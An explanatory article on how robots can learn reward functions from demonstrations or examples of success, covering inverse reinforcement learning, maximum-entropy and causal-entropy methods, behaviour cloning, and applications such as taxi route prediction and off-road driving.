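# Learning robot reward functions from demonstrations and from examples of success

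## Why robots need learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A reward function scores each situation the machine reaches, and training adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. In a board game, the rules already define a win, so the reward function takes a line of code. For a robot that handles objects, somebody has to design the reward function, and this has proved hard enough that researchers have developed ways to learn it from data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recordings of someone doing the task. A second approach trains a success classifier, a model that estimates from an observation, such as a camera image, whether the task is done, and uses its output as the reward.

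In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, to gently place a plate it was already holding into a particular slot of a dish rack. When they wrote the reward by hand as a cost, which is a negative reward that training minimizes, the robot learned a fast, aggressive motion and cracked one of the plates during training. When they instead learned the cost from 25 to 30 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in every test.

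### The vocabulary, with a plate and a rack

The definitions here follow the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). The state $s$ is a description of the situation complete enough that nothing earlier matters for predicting what comes next. For the PR2 it consisted of the joint angles, the gripper's position and orientation relative to its target, and how fast each of these was changing. An action $a$ is what the robot does at one time step, which for the PR2 was to apply a set of torques with its motors. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. They cover all the physics, including what happens when the rim of a plate catches on a wire, and for most manipulation tasks nobody knows them exactly.

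A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Running it once from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of one attempt at racking the plate. The return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for a racked plate is worth about 0.61 if it arrives after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and can use the robot's own attempts instead of a formula for the dynamics.

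A search of this kind could break a plate. Suppose it minimizes the gripper's distance from the slot, summed over all time steps. The sum is smallest for the motion that closes the distance soonest, so a slam gets a lower total than a careful approach. Nothing in the sum penalizes the slam unless the designer has added a term for speed or force near the rack.

### Why physical tasks resist hand-written rewards

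The designer can add such terms, but then has to weigh them against each other. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that must push a heavy object to a target. A single number has to reward walking, keeping balance, making contact and pushing smoothly, and too much weight on any of these destabilises the rest. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes much the same point about driving, where a driver trades off many things in a way that is difficult to write down exactly.

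Measuring the quantities in a reward is a bigger problem than choosing their weights, because the weights are only useful if the program can measure what it is weighing. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) includes a simulated dish-rack task with a short reward: a bonus when the plate sits in the slot at the right position and orientation, a smaller bonus for bringing the arm home afterwards, and light penalties on joint speed and abrupt changes of action. The simulator stores the plate's pose, so the reward can be computed from it directly. On a real robot with a camera, another program has to find the plate and the slot in the image before a hand-written reward can test whether the plate is in the slot. Learning directly from images was supposed to make that kind of perception system unnecessary.

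The usual solution is to add sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists some that earlier projects needed: thermal cameras to track a fluid, motion capture to follow objects, and an accelerometer on a door to detect its movement. Each new task requires new sensors, which homes and warehouses usually lack.

A robot can earn its full reward without doing the task if the reward is based on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal such as the position of the robot's own gripper. Singh and colleagues tried this proxy on a task in which an arm had to drape a cloth over a box. They rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper close to the correct final position. The arm moved there in a straight line and earned its reward, but it left the cloth undraped because no straight-line motion can do the task.

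Language models now write many of these rewards. In systems such as Eureka, a model proposes reward code, the system trains a policy on each candidate, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, reports that the resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But like hand-written rewards, the code reads the simulator's state, which isn't available on a physical robot. Reward scores can also mislead. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a simulated humanoid trained with a Eureka reward threw a package it had been instructed to push. In the benchmark, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the benchmark's authors also judged from video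 whether policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings tracked the official scores closely on tabletop manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on the caregiving tasks (0.36), plausibly because contact force hardly shows on video. Learned rewards that work from images alone could miss excessive force for the same reason.

Some methods avoid the problem without a learned reward. One is to write the reward in a simulator, train the policy there and transfer it to the real robot, which *RARM* (2026) lists among the standard approaches. This is a serious competitor to learned rewards where a good simulator of the task exists. Another is to reward only success instead of using graded rewards, as many recent systems do according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026). This requires no weights, but a person, a sensor or a classifier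 still has to decide what counts as success on the real robot. The robot also gets little guidance until it first succeeds, which is part of why *Dream2Reward* (2026) still calls reward design a central bottleneck for robotic manipulation.

### Demonstrations and examples of success

A learned reward needs evidence of what the person wants, and the two families of methods take it in different forms.

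Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations recorded as full trajectories, which include every state and usually the actions. For the dish rack, Finn and colleagues collected theirs by kinesthetic teaching, in which a person takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task. Demonstrators can also steer the robot by remote control. They must be able to do the task well with the robot's body, because the method treats the recordings as close to the best behaviour available. Singh and colleagues consider providing such demonstrations a heavy burden, and unintuitive for most people. They also object that showing the robot how to do a task gives up one of the attractions of reinforcement learning, that the robot can find its own way to do it.

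A success classifier requires less of the person, who doesn't have to move the arm. The person arranges the finished state, photographs it through the robot's camera, and repeats this with enough variety. Singh and colleagues used 80 such images for each of three tasks. During training, the robot also showed the person an image from time to time and asked whether it counted as a success. It did this 25 times for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for the cloth and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. The person could not have labeled every state, because a training run can pass through tens or even hundreds of thousands of them, so the classifier labels the rest.

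A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, here "done" and "not done", usually by computing a probability. A false positive is a failure that it labels a success, such as a plate leaning against the outside of the rack. A false negative is a success that it labels a failure, perhaps a properly racked plate under an unfamiliar light. The two errors may matter about equally in ordinary use, but false positives are worse when the classifier supplies a reward. A false negative slows learning by withholding the reward for a success, whereas a false positive rewards the robot for failing, so training pushes the policy towards that failure.

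Examples of success are easier to collect than demonstrations, but they contain less information. A photograph of a plate in its slot doesn't show how hard the robot put it there. A success classifier trained on such photographs could have ruled out the motion that cracked the PR2's plate only if the crack was visible. The demonstrations did show how gently to place the plate, and the cost function that Finn and colleagues learned could account for this because the gripper's velocity was one of its inputs.

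### Copying the actions instead

Given demonstrations, the simplest thing to do is skip the reward. Behaviour cloning treats the recorded pairs of state and action as a supervised learning problem: fit a policy that, in each recorded state, outputs something close to what the demonstrator did. It needs no trial and error and no reward function. (Photographs of finished states contain no actions, so a success classifier's data leave nothing to clone.)

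The weakness of cloning appears when the policy runs on its own. If it lowers the plate a few millimetres too far to the left, the robot enters a state slightly outside the demonstrations. The fitted policy is a little less accurate there, so the next error is likely to be larger and to carry the robot further from them. Gammelli and colleagues discuss this as covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the robot meets in use.

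Cloning errors accumulate fairly mildly when the set of states and actions is finite, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recounts. Robot arms have continuous actions, and for these *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a broad class of cloning algorithms can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the error on the demonstrator's own states is small. These are worst-case results, and the errors can be reduced by having the policy commit to short sequences of actions at a time or having the demonstrator explore more while recording. Another remedy, DAgger, lets the robot act, has the expert give the right action for each state it reached, and retrains the robot on the answers, but this takes more of the expert's time.

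A reward function can assign a number to the stray plate's state, a few millimetres to the left, even though no demonstrator ever visited it, and the robot can practise until it finds a way back. The reward can also remain useful when circumstances differ from those in the recording. Gammelli and colleagues compare two ways of learning to cross a city from a driver's example routes. A cloned policy reproduces the driver's turns, so it has no example to follow at an intersection the driver never passed. A learned reward might capture the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which a robot can act on anywhere. A learned reward can also carry over to a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's, even though the demonstrator's actions may be wrong for that robot.

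Evidence for this kind of reuse on real robots is mixed. Finn and colleagues successfully used the cost function learned in the dish rack task to train new policies for other slot positions. On a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, new policies trained with the finished cost function succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 84.7% when the robot kept learning the cost function while practising with the cup in its new position.

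### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find the reward function that a given optimal behaviour optimises. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, the dynamics and the whole policy are known, and the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list of numbers, one per state. We can label the actions so that the demonstrator chooses $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

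The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards. Under the demonstrator's policy the values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would lead, on average, to better next states. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison, since the robot collects it whatever it does next. (The lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the same steps.) What remains is $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$, or, with the values written out,

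$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the same condition for a policy that takes different actions in different states.

A simplified version of the plate example has two states, held and racked, and two actions, lower and wait. Lowering a held plate racks it, waiting leaves it in the hand, and a racked plate stays racked. If the demonstrator lowers the plate, the condition reduces to $R(\text{racked}) \geq R(\text{held})$. Rewards of 1 for racked and 0 for held satisfy this, as do 100 and 0, or −4 and −5.

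A reward $R$ that is zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because the left side is then zero whatever the dynamics and policy, and the condition only requires it to be at least zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this solution is useless because it makes every other policy optimal as well. The robot receives the same reward whether it racks the plate or drops it. Any constant reward has the same defect. More demonstrations cannot rule out the zero reward, since, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, it would still fit if one watched the same demonstrator in any number of different environments.

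Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among the rewards that pass. Their linear programme maximises the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action, summed over states. It subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, to keep the solution simple, and caps the size of each reward. These are heuristics, and the answer depends on them. In the toy problem, any $\lambda$ below 1 gives the racked state the maximum reward and the held state the minimum, while any $\lambda$ above 1 brings back zero reward everywhere. Later methods replaced the criterion, first by matching the average features of the demonstrator's behaviour and then with the maximum-entropy model. Under that model, a zero reward would make all trajectories about equally likely, so thirty careful placements of a plate are evidence against it.

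## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning works

### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, which is an easier goal than recovering the reward itself. This is possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$, where $f(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state. In driving, one feature might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might be 1 if the car is in the middle lane. The designer has to supply the features but not the weights $w$.

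With such a reward, the expected return of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Here $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\right]$ is the policy's list of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature in an average attempt. Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and $\mu(\pi)$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$. Then

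$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\leq\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\leq\; \epsilon$$

whatever the weights are. A robot that matches the features can't fall more than $\epsilon$ short of the demonstrator's return.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy by repeatedly finding the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, training an optimal policy for those weights, and adding it to the collection. It stops when the margin shrinks to $\epsilon$. Before each attempt, the robot picks one of the collected policies at random, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the demonstrator's. The worst-case bound on the number of demonstrations is loose. With two features, it requires about 1,750 demonstrations to come within 10% of the highest possible return with 95% probability, though far fewer may be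 enough in practice.

Feature matching can't distinguish between very different behaviours that have the same averages. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached both totals.

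### The least committed distribution

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), from the same group, chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the features. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is highest when all trajectories are equally likely, and it would be very low for the driver who makes all of a month's bridge crossings in one trip.

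The derivation is simplest when the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action has only one possible outcome. Let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of the features along trajectory $\tau$ (Ziebart and colleagues leave out the discount factor), and let $\tilde f$ be the average of these sums over the demonstrations. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

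The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero. This gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The partition function $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers $\theta$, introduced to enforce the constraints, also serve as reward weights, with $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ as the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely.

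It remains to find the weights. Under this distribution, the average log probability of the demonstrations is $\ell(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average of $f(\tau)$ weighted by $P(\tau)$, so

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau).$$

The gradient of $\ell$ is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If the demonstrator drove fewer miles of interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes down. The function $\ell$ has no local maxima other than its global maximum, where the gradient is zero and the predicted counts therefore match the demonstrated ones. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then holds for a robot that draws its trajectories from $P$.

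### Three routes past a wet floor

Suppose someone steers a delivery robot across a room ten times. There are three possible routes, and the two features are each route's length and how much of it is wet.

| Route | Metres | Wet metres | Trips | Total reward at the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | −12.93 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 7 | −11.68 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1 | −13.62 |

The demonstrated routes average 5.7 metres in length, with 0.4 wet metres. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third and predicts averages of 5.667 metres and 0.667 wet metres. Subtracting these from the demonstrated averages gives a gradient of (0.033, −0.267). The first update therefore lowers the weight on wet metres and slightly raises the weight on length, as if the demonstrator preferred longer routes.

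Later steps of the fit correct this. If the wet weight were −0.35 and the length weight still 0, the model would predict the right amount of wet floor. But it would also predict equally many trips along B and C, giving an average length of 6 metres. The gradient for length would then be −0.3, which would lower that weight. The fit ends at weights of about −1.95 per metre and −2.57 per wet metre, where the predicted shares are 20%, 70% and 10%. The match is exact only because there are so few routes. The two averages, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, are enough to determine all three probabilities.

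The weights can be checked by hand. Routes B and C differ by one dry metre, and the demonstrator took B seven times as often, so the penalty for a dry metre must be $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. The penalty for a wet metre is 1.95 + 2.57 = 4.52, or 2.3 times as large, so the demonstrator seems willing to go about 1.3 metres further to avoid a metre of wet floor.

This trade-off depends only on the ratio of the weights, while their overall size describes how consistently the demonstrator follows it. Doubling both weights would leave the trade-off unchanged but raise the share of route B from 70% to 91%. The weights also apply to routes nobody has taken. If a fourth route opened that was 5 metres long, with one metre wet, its total reward would be −12.30 and the model would assign it 27% of the trips.

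Ten trips are too few to estimate these weights reliably. The single trip along C determines the length weight. If two trips had followed C and six had followed B, the length weight would be −1.10 per metre instead of −1.95. If none had followed C, the likelihood would keep improving as the length weight fell towards minus infinity. This is one reason to penalise large weights, as the training procedure of Ziebart and colleagues does in effect. The choice of features matters at least as much as the number of trips. Without the wetness feature, the best-fitting length weight is about +0.02, implying that the demonstrator slightly prefers longer routes.

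A robot that maximises the learned reward will behave differently from the demonstrator. It takes route B every time, so it travels 6 metres on average, compared with the demonstrator's 5.7. Because its features no longer match the demonstrator's, the guarantee no longer applies. If the demonstrator cared only about distance, the robot would do slightly worse. Maximising is an improvement if the trips along A and C were mistakes, which is how MaxEnt IRL interprets them.

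### Computing the visits

A program can compute the gradient without listing every trajectory, which would be infeasible because four actions and twenty steps already give about a trillion action sequences. The predicted feature counts equal $\sum_s D(s) f(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, and two sweeps through the states are enough to find $D$. For deterministic dynamics with a fixed goal, the sweeps work as follows.

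The backward pass starts from the goal. It computes a number $Z_s$ for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to get from $s$ to the goal. The program sets $Z_s$ to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies

$$Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

to the other states, where $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$ and $s'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. These sums give the action probabilities directly:

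$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}.$$

The probability of an action is the total weight of the remaining routes that begin with it, divided by the total weight of all remaining routes. If route A goes left from the room's entrance, while B and C go right and split later, the right-hand branch has a probability of 80% with the fitted weights. At the later fork, B gets seven eighths of that 80%, so its overall probability is 70%, as it should be.

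The forward pass places probability 1 on the starting state and moves it through the network one step at a time according to $\pi$. $D(s)$ is the total probability that state $s$ receives over all the steps. The program then subtracts the predicted feature counts from the demonstrated ones, uses the difference to update the weights, and runs the backward pass again.

Loops in the network can make the partition function infinite. This happens, for example, if every state has two ways onward and each step has a reward greater than $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$, because the number of trajectories then grows with length faster than their weights shrink. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this on road networks by limiting path length.

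### When actions have random outcomes

On a wet floor, the same motor command can leave the robot upright or on its side. To handle this, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the outcome of every action in every state in advance. Given one such draw, the dynamics are deterministic and the formula above applies, with a partition function that depends on the draw. The exact answer averages over all possible draws, which is generally intractable. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. The result is

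$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In the backward pass, $Z_{s'}$ becomes its average over the possible next states.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye later derived this formula without the heuristic assumption in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Among all distributions that match the demonstrated features, the formula gives the one closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This derivation justifies the formula better, but it doesn't make the formula a good description of someone who faces real risks.

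Suppose the robot can go round the wet patch for a total reward of 1, or cross it for a reward of 3 if it stays upright and −3 if it falls, with equal chances. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so the detour is better. But the formula gives the detour a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and the crossing a weight of $\tfrac12 e^3 + \tfrac12 e^{-3} \approx 10.1$, so it predicts that the demonstrator will cross 79% of the time. It also predicts that nearly all of these crossings will succeed. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain why in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Moving the transition probabilities into the exponent adds the logarithm of each one to the total reward, as though the demonstrator could secure a lucky outcome by giving up some reward. Here, staying upright lowers the total by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a learner using this formula sees a demonstrator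 avoid the patch, it will tend to underestimate how much a successful crossing is worth to them.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to information. A demonstrator doesn't know whether the robot will slip until after choosing to cross, so the slip can't influence the choice. They replaced the entropy of the whole trajectory with the causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choice of actions, given what the demonstrator knows at the time:

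$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The entropy of the whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximising only the causal entropy avoids this.

The solution is a policy that satisfies the soft Bellman equations. With a discount factor, in Gleave and Toyer's version, they are

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

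$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing under the policy, and $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an optimal policy, $V(s)$ is the maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over all actions. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth version of that maximum.

In logarithmic form, the earlier backward pass differs from the soft Bellman equation only in what it adds to the reward. The earlier method adds the logarithm of the average of $Z_{s'}$, while the soft Bellman equation adds the average of the logarithm. The first is never smaller than the second, and the gap between them is the unwarranted optimism. For the wet patch, the value of crossing is 2.31 under the earlier method and 0 under the soft Bellman equation, so the predicted share of crossings falls from 79% to 27%. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to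 only one next state, so the two methods agree. In both methods, the gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the predicted ones.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They produced five 100-step flights by adding noise to a hovering controller, and learned a cost function from them. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are clearly the best behaviour, did poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. A controller optimised for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. This success depended partly on the task, since their guarantee for the optimised controller requires a quadratic cost.

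### The demonstrator as an entropy-regularised learner

The soft Bellman equations also solve a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose that a robot earns, besides its reward, a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. At a single state with $\alpha = 1$, the robot chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) - \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$. The same Lagrange multiplier calculation as before gives $\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)}$ and a maximum of $\log \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$, which are the soft Bellman equations again.

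MaxEnt IRL can therefore be read as assuming that the demonstrator is an entropy-regularised learner and inferring the reward it was trained on. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) states this assumption and sets the temperature $\alpha$ to 1, which loses no generality because only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy. (Doubling the weights in the wet-floor example has the same effect as halving the temperature.) As Gleave and Toyer point out, the entropy bonus lets the model treat bad actions as random mistakes, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it. Human errors aren't always random in this way, and the learned reward is less accurate when they aren't.

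Researchers often mix the causal and non-causal versions. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation*, for example, defines the demonstrator by the entropy-regularised objective but writes the probability of a trajectory with the 2008 formula, which includes the transition probabilities. The two descriptions agree only when the dynamics are deterministic. Many robot tasks are close enough to deterministic that mixing them does little harm, but the choice matters in tasks where slipping or dropping things is common.

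### A correction to the published algorithm

The 2008 algorithm also computes the expected visits only approximately when the dynamics are random, an error that went largely unnoticed for more than a decade. Snoswell and colleagues demonstrated the error, and Ziebart confirmed it in correspondence with them. A revised version from 2010 has the same fault, as do most implementations available online.

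The error is in the forward pass. Under the formula for $P(\tau)$, reward affects both the choice of actions and their outcomes, so high-reward outcomes are more likely than under the dynamics alone. The published algorithm accounts for the effect on actions but moves the probability forward with the unmodified dynamics. In Snoswell and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state. The published algorithm finds equal visits to all states whatever the reward, but the formula predicts more visits to states with higher reward.

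The exact algorithm calculates, for each transition, the total weight of all the ways to reach it and the total weight of all the ways to continue after it. It multiplies these two totals by the transition's own weight, then divides by the partition function to get the transition's probability. The algorithm also accepts demonstrations of different lengths. The program pads the shorter ones with a dummy state that gives no reward, and this padding made it about ten times faster on a small grid and a hundred times faster on a larger one.

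The algorithms were compared on FrozenLake, a standard test with 16 states in which the agent often slips in a direction it didn't choose. The error was the true value lost by following the best policy for the learned reward, summed over the states. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the revision.

These results show that exact inference learned a better reward in this test, but not that the formula describes demonstrators well. In the counterexample, a real demonstrator would visit all the states equally often because their actions make no difference. The old algorithm predicts this, unlike the formula. The formula's optimism also seems to affect the results in FrozenLake, where even the best policy reaches the goal only about 82% of the time. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts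 from the demonstrations, the remaining error disappeared, as one might expect of a model in which chance outcomes favour the demonstrator. They didn't compare their algorithm with maximum causal entropy IRL, which would be the more natural choice when outcomes are random.

### Learning from taxi drivers

MaxEnt IRL's first large test was on roads, where the dynamics are close to deterministic. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated each of the network's more than 300,000 road segments as a state, with about 900,000 possible transitions between states. The 22 features measured the miles driven for each road type, speed category and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The same feature weights were used for all destinations. After discarding trips that were too short, too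 noisy or went in circles, they trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

Drivers often don't take the fastest route, which is part of the reason to learn a reward here. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

The main alternative to MaxEnt IRL in the taxi study was an action-level model, in which the probability of a turn at each junction is proportional to the exponential of the value of the best route that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that has three equally good routes between two points. Two of the routes share their first stretch, and the third is separate from the start. The action-level model gives each of the two options at the first junction 50% because they are equally good, so the two routes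 that share a stretch get 25% each. Under this model, the routes' probabilities change on the return trip. MaxEnt IRL compares whole routes, so it gives each one a probability of one third in both directions.

This distortion, known as label bias, can mean that the best route is not the most likely, because routes through parts of the network with many junctions lose probability at each one. Comparing whole routes, however, makes the probabilities depend on how the map is drawn. If a map recorded one of the three roads as two parallel lanes, the model would count the lanes as separate routes and predict a larger share of the traffic on that road.

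| Method | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-level model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL's most likely route matched 78.79% of the real route's distance, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route. Most of this gain comes from learning road costs from drivers, since the action-level model with learned costs was only about one percentage point behind MaxEnt IRL. The two models differ more clearly in the probabilities they assign. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt IRL gave a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action-level model did. This matters for tasks such as predicting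 a driver's destination from the first part of the trip, which require comparing probabilities rather than choosing one best route.

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, Portugal. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest one, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest route. Random dynamics can't explain the 2008 algorithm's poor performance, because each turn on their road network had only one possible outcome. The poor performance is also hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. A likely explanation is that Ziebart and colleagues summed over only a fixed set of reasonably good paths in the Pittsburgh study, rather than all paths. If so, the Porto test is evidence against the published pseudocode more than against the original findings.

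### Neural-network rewards and current uses

Somebody still had to choose the 22 road features, and a weighted sum can't express interactions between them, such as a turn that is unpleasant only on a fast road. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The rest of the method stays almost the same. For a network $r = g(f, \theta)$, the gradient of the demonstrations' log likelihood is

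$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\tilde D(s) - D(s)\big) \, \frac{\partial g(f(s), \theta)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\tilde D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visited state $s$ and $D(s)$ is how often the model predicts a visit. The program computes the difference in visits as before and passes it back through the network as an error signal. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than predicted, training raises its reward. A network with a single linear output gives the 2008 method as a special case.

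Convolutional layers also let the network take in the surroundings of a state and learn its own spatial features from a map. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated benchmarks, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It performed about as well as the best existing methods on one benchmark and better on the other, where the true reward depended on the features in a more complicated way.

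With a non-linear reward, the log likelihood may have local maxima, and training no longer ensures that the learned behavior matches the demonstrations on any chosen list of features. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy argument for the method doesn't carry over to such rewards, although the method seems to work well in practice. It still needs a model of the dynamics for its two sweeps. Such a model is reasonable to expect for a vehicle on a map but not for a robot arm stacking plates, so in cases like the arm, researchers estimate the partition function from sampled trajectories instead.

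Vehicles have therefore remained a natural use of MaxEnt IRL. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists several recent applications to autonomous driving, but notes that IRL in this field needs a lot of data and produces models that are hard to interpret, among other challenges. *TravSUITE* (2026) uses the method to teach a vehicle which ground it can cross. Its networks learn from recordings of an expert driving over the terrain to turn sensor readings into a costmap, a grid that assigns a cost to each patch of ground. A separate map, learned from the same drives, gives the highest safe speed for each patch.

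The update rule in *TravSUITE* is still the difference between the expert's visits and the learner's, but the learner's visits come from a single trajectory instead of an average over all trajectories. A sampling-based planner optimises this trajectory under the current costmap, using a simple model of how the vehicle steers. This takes much less computation than a full backward and forward pass, but the update no longer uses the probabilities of the other routes, which were the main advantage of MaxEnt IRL in the taxi study.

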